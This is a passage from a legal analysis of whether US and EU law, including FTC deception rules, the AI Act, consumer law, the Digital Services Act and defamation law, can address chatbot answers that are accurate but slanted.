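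An ordinary answer about the Seattle strike isn't commercial speech under that approach. Paying for the chatbot doesn't change this, just as paying for a newspaper doesn't make its articles commercial speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, identify one exception that could cover accurate answers. If a chatbot recommends a product because its developer has a hidden financial interest, the recommendation may be deceptive advertising even if every sentence about the product is correct, because the reader would be misled about why the chatbot recommended it.

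A company's advertisement for its chatbot is commercial speech, though the answers it advertises are not. Courts have drawn a similar line between books and their advertisements. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a federal judge found two misrepresentations in the marketing of a book on type 2 diabetes. The advertisements said the book's programme had nothing to do with changing the reader's diet, although part of it was about diet. They also said science had proved the programme could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although nobody had tested it. But the judge would not assess whether the book's medical theories had adequate scientific support.

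Szóka and colleagues add that encyclopedias have long promised more than AI companies do. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias "of any kind". The FTC has often pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods, but never over the objectivity of their entries.

### The "Fair and Balanced" petition

In 2004, the FTC considered a petition from two advocacy groups, MoveOn.org and Common Cause, over Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". The groups alleged that the channel consistently distorted its reports to promote the Republican Party, and asked the FTC to order it to stop using the slogan, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *FTC petition challenges Fox slogan*. Fox News called the petition a publicity stunt.

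The groups did not ask the FTC to change Fox's coverage. PR Watch's *Vulpes* quotes Chellie Pingree, the president of Common Cause, as saying that Fox had no legal obligation to be fair and balanced, "just not to market itself as fair and balanced".

The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused to act. Eggerton's *FTC Won't Investigate Fox Slogan* reports that he said the agency could not evaluate the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue", a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. He knew of no case in which the FTC had investigated a news organisation's slogan.

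Muris's reasoning is easier to follow if one works through what the FTC would have had to prove. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, set out the three elements of deception:

1. A company made a representation, omitted something or engaged in a practice. Fox had advertised itself with the slogan.
2. This was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. Viewers would have to take the slogan literally, and the coverage would have to be unbalanced.
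3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect consumers' choices. Some viewers might plausibly have chosen the channel because they expected balance.

The FTC would have struggled with the second element because it would have had to decide which stories deserved coverage and how much time each side should have had. Szóka and colleagues point out that Fox adopted the slogan "Most watched. Most trusted." in 2017. By contrast, anyone can check the first half of that slogan against audience figures.

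A company that advertised its chatbot as balanced would put the FTC in much the same position. The agency could measure a chatbot more easily than a news channel, because it could ask the same question hundreds of times, but it would still have to choose a definition of balance. In the audits described earlier, OpenAI's models scored close to Google's on paired prompts but far behind them when the *Washington Post* checked single answers. If the FTC chose one of those tests over the other, it would be deciding what counts as a fair answer.

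The problem largely disappears if the company chooses the test. If it advertised that its chatbot scored 95% for even-handedness on a named, published set of questions, the FTC could rerun the test and compare the scores without deciding whether the test is good.

### Free-speech objections to the FTC's statement

The FTC's 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception has revived the dispute over Fox's slogan. Critics argue that the agency would need an official version of the truth to enforce it. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer because readers expect accuracy. They warn that a future FTC with different politics could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

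They also argue that the proposal targets a viewpoint, partly because it builds on the 2025 order, which listed ideas the administration rejects. Jindia and colleagues add that the proposal doesn't define key terms, so companies can't tell what the FTC would punish. The ACLU (2026) sees the proposal as a thinly veiled attempt to override state AI laws. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state laws threaten the speech rights of developers and users, but questions whether the agency has the authority to intervene.

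The option to disclose raises the compelled-speech problem again. A company could safely publish its actual instructions. But if the FTC expected it to announce that its chatbot was not designed to give the best possible answer, the company would have to adopt the government's opinion of its work to comply.

Even a non-binding statement can change what companies do. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors stopped selling the books, and the Court treated the practice as unconstitutional censorship. The Future of Free Speech (2026) predicts that companies will similarly tune their systems toward whatever the current administration prefers.

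Defenders of enforcement can answer much of this by separating a company's promises from its chatbot's content. Sayyed criticises the FTC's draft but explains that deception law punishes a company when its product doesn't match what the company says about it. The company can keep any slant if it describes the product honestly. Fraud is also one of the few traditional categories of speech that government can restrict because of its content. Pingree made essentially the same argument about Fox.

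Szóka and colleagues reject that distinction because they think the FTC can't check a promise of objectivity without judging whether the answers are objective. The Fox case shows they are right about general promises, but they are less convincing about the verifiable claims to which Sayyed would limit enforcement. If a company said it never instructed its model to favour a political party, investigators could check by reading the instructions, without forming an opinion about the Seattle strike.

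The FTC can enforce companies' promises about instructions, sources and named tests, but probably not the broad promise of the "best output" that it infers from their marketing. Enforcing the specific promises would catch some hidden steering but little latent bias. Strict enforcement could also lead cautious companies to replace checkable promises with vague slogans, which courts treat as puffery.

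Szóka and colleagues would rely on competition instead, since users can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. That works for people who already suspect a slant, but many participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment did not, and people reading about history they don't know have even less reason to check another source.

### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The EU also protects freedom of expression, but its Charter of Fundamental Rights allows proportionate restrictions for legitimate aims. Courts there therefore wouldn't reject rules on slanted content almost automatically, as US courts would. The AI Act comes closest to addressing opinion shift directly. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

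The ban applies only when a system meets every element of the definition:

| Element of Article 5(1)(a) | An unintentionally slanted summary of the Seattle strike |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably not met. Readers can see the text, and nobody set out to manipulate them. |
| Its objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful. A small shift in opinion is not a change in behaviour, and readers of the AI summaries recalled more facts than readers of Wikipedia. |
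| It causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove. Someone might vote differently on a labour issue, but many other things affect a vote. |
| It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not met in any ordinary case. |

Because the second element includes the word "effect", a company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm either. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission also accepts that a system could learn manipulative techniques during training without anyone designing them. So a company couldn't escape the ban just by showing that a slant was an accident. But a regulator would still have to show that the system used a manipulative technique, which is hard to argue for ordinary selection and emphasis because every summary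 involves them.

Health answers are a more plausible target for regulation. Someone who drank raw milk because of a one-sided summary like the one Xu and colleagues tested could become seriously ill. But the evidence still falls short of what a regulator would need, because their benefit-framed summaries did not significantly increase people's intention to consume the products.

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show compliance by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks developers must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines this risk as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important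 decision-makers.

The code is useful because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour and requires testing before a disaster happens. But the words "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a campaign, so a developer could follow the code by testing whether its model helps propagandists, without measuring whether the model's default answers about history shift opinion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's underlying duties in some other way.

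### Accurate but misleading under EU consumer law

Under EU consumer law, accurate information can be misleading. Article 6 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a commercial practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". Article 7 covers omitting important information or presenting it unclearly.

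Suppose an electronics store's chatbot recommends a printer. It correctly says that the printer is the cheapest on sale and has good reviews, but leaves out that its ink costs three times as much as other brands'. A customer who bought it on that advice could have a strong complaint, although the chatbot told her nothing false.

The store's intentions would not matter. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC gave a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered. He timed his cancellation by that date and paid two providers for the same few days. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single mistaken statement to a single consumer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional and cost him very little. That reasoning fits chatbots well, because they write a separate answer for each person.

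The directive is much less useful for questions about history or politics. It applies only when a practice is likely to make the consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken, such as buying a product or cancelling a contract. Courts interpret the term broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop, but it doesn't cover forming a view on whether workers should strike.

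The practice must also promote, sell or supply a product. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the directive did not apply to a German newspaper publisher that had run sponsored articles for other companies without labelling them properly, because the publisher was not promoting its own product. An independent chatbot that gives an unpaid opinion on printers might fall outside the directive for the same reason. A separate rule requires a search service to disclose any payment from a manufacturer for a higher place in its results.

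As in the United States, regulators could instead examine how a company sells the chatbot itself. If the company attracted subscribers by promising impartial answers and knew that its own tests showed otherwise, subscribing would be the transactional decision. European regulators would have an advantage over the FTC because the directive expressly covers a misleading overall presentation, but they would still need a workable measure of impartiality.

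### Civic discourse under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates large online services rather than individual answers. Under Article 34, very large platforms and search engines must assess the risks of their services at least once a year. They must also do so before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as testing and adapting algorithms. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

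These duties don't depend on intent, false statements or a purchase, so they suit unintended slant better than the other laws. A search company could assess whether its summaries consistently favour one side of political questions, then change how it selects sources or move the summaries down the page. But the DSA doesn't define civic discourse or set a maximum slant. A company could argue that a shift in opinion of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale is not a negative effect, particularly if readers also learn more. Companies must also respect freedom of expression when choosing measures.

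The strictest duties apply only to services that the Commission has formally designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This produces uneven coverage of AI tools:

| Service | Position under the DSA's strictest rules |
|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Covered as parts of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023 |
| AI answers in Microsoft's Bing | Covered as part of Bing, also designated in 2023 |
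| Grok inside X | Covered as part of X. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok's deployment there in January 2026. |
| ChatGPT's search feature | Far above the threshold, with about 120 million monthly EU users in mid-2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. |
| A chatbot that answers only from its model's memory | Unclear, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that searches websites |

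The last two rows matter most here. People can ask ChatGPT about the Seattle strike with or without a web search, and a designation limited to search might cover only the answer that uses one.

The DSA could also help researchers measure how much answers shift opinion. Article 40 lets researchers vetted by national regulators request non-public data from designated services to study these risks, and detailed rules for such requests took effect in October 2025. A team might ask Google for a privacy-protected sample of questions about strikes, the summaries people saw, and the sources the system considered but did not use, which outside auditors can't currently obtain. Companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets or create security problems, so access may be slow. But the Commission has shown that it will enforce the related duty to share public data, since X's failure to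 meet that duty contributed to the €120 million fine it received in December 2025.

### Liability for false summaries

Courts have a much stronger legal basis for intervening when a summary is false. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok produced the false claim that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. The court treated the claim as xAI's own, although Grok had generated it.

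The same month, a court in Frankfurt rejected a doctors' association's complaint about a Google AI Overview on a surgical procedure. The court accepted that false medical information in an overview could break competition law, but found that this overview, read as a whole, was not wrong. The outcome of both German cases depended on whether the AI text was false, and an accurate but one-sided account would have been even harder to challenge.

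American defamation law also requires a false statement. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements that its AI tools made about him, and *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Google failed in July to have the case dismissed. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is difficult when a model generated the statement and no employee read it first. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove actual malice using what the chatbot allegedly revealed about its maker.

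A publisher can occasionally be liable for defamation even when every sentence it printed is true. In a Tennessee case from 1978, a newspaper reported that a woman had shot another woman after finding her own husband at the victim's home. It left out that the victim's husband and two neighbours were there too. Readers would have assumed an affair. The state's supreme court held that the literal truth of each sentence was no defence because the article as a whole conveyed something false.

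A chatbot could make the same mistake with a private person's life. The rule won't help readers of the Seattle summary, because it applies only when a text implies a false fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation. Stressing the strikers' solidarity implies nothing false about anyone, even if it makes readers view strikes more favourably.

### How far each law reaches

| Law | What triggers it | Is intent necessary? | Reach over accurate but slanted answers |
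|---|---|---|---|
| US law requiring balanced answers (hypothetical) | A chatbot omits or underplays a view | No | Direct, but probably unconstitutional after *Moody* |
| US compelled disclosure | A statute requires a company to publish information | No | Indirect. Facts such as system instructions are safest, and verdicts on slant probably fail. |
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act | A claim or omission misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices | No | Covers specific promises about the chatbot and hidden sponsorship, but not an answer's emphasis |
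| US defamation law | A false statement or implication harms a person's reputation | At least negligence in most cases, and actual malice for public figures | Only when true statements imply a false fact about someone |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative techniques distort a decision and make significant harm likely | Not for the distortion or the harm, though the technique must be subliminal or purposeful | Very limited, with health answers the likeliest case |
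| EU code for general-purpose AI | A powerful model could enable strategic manipulation | The definition implies a strategy | Risk assessment only, and default answers may fall outside it |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A misleading presentation affects a transactional decision | No | Strong for shopping advice and for how companies sell chatbots, but absent for opinions on history or politics |
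| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A designated service creates a risk to civic discourse or elections | No | The broadest, but it regulates whole services and sets no standard for a single answer |
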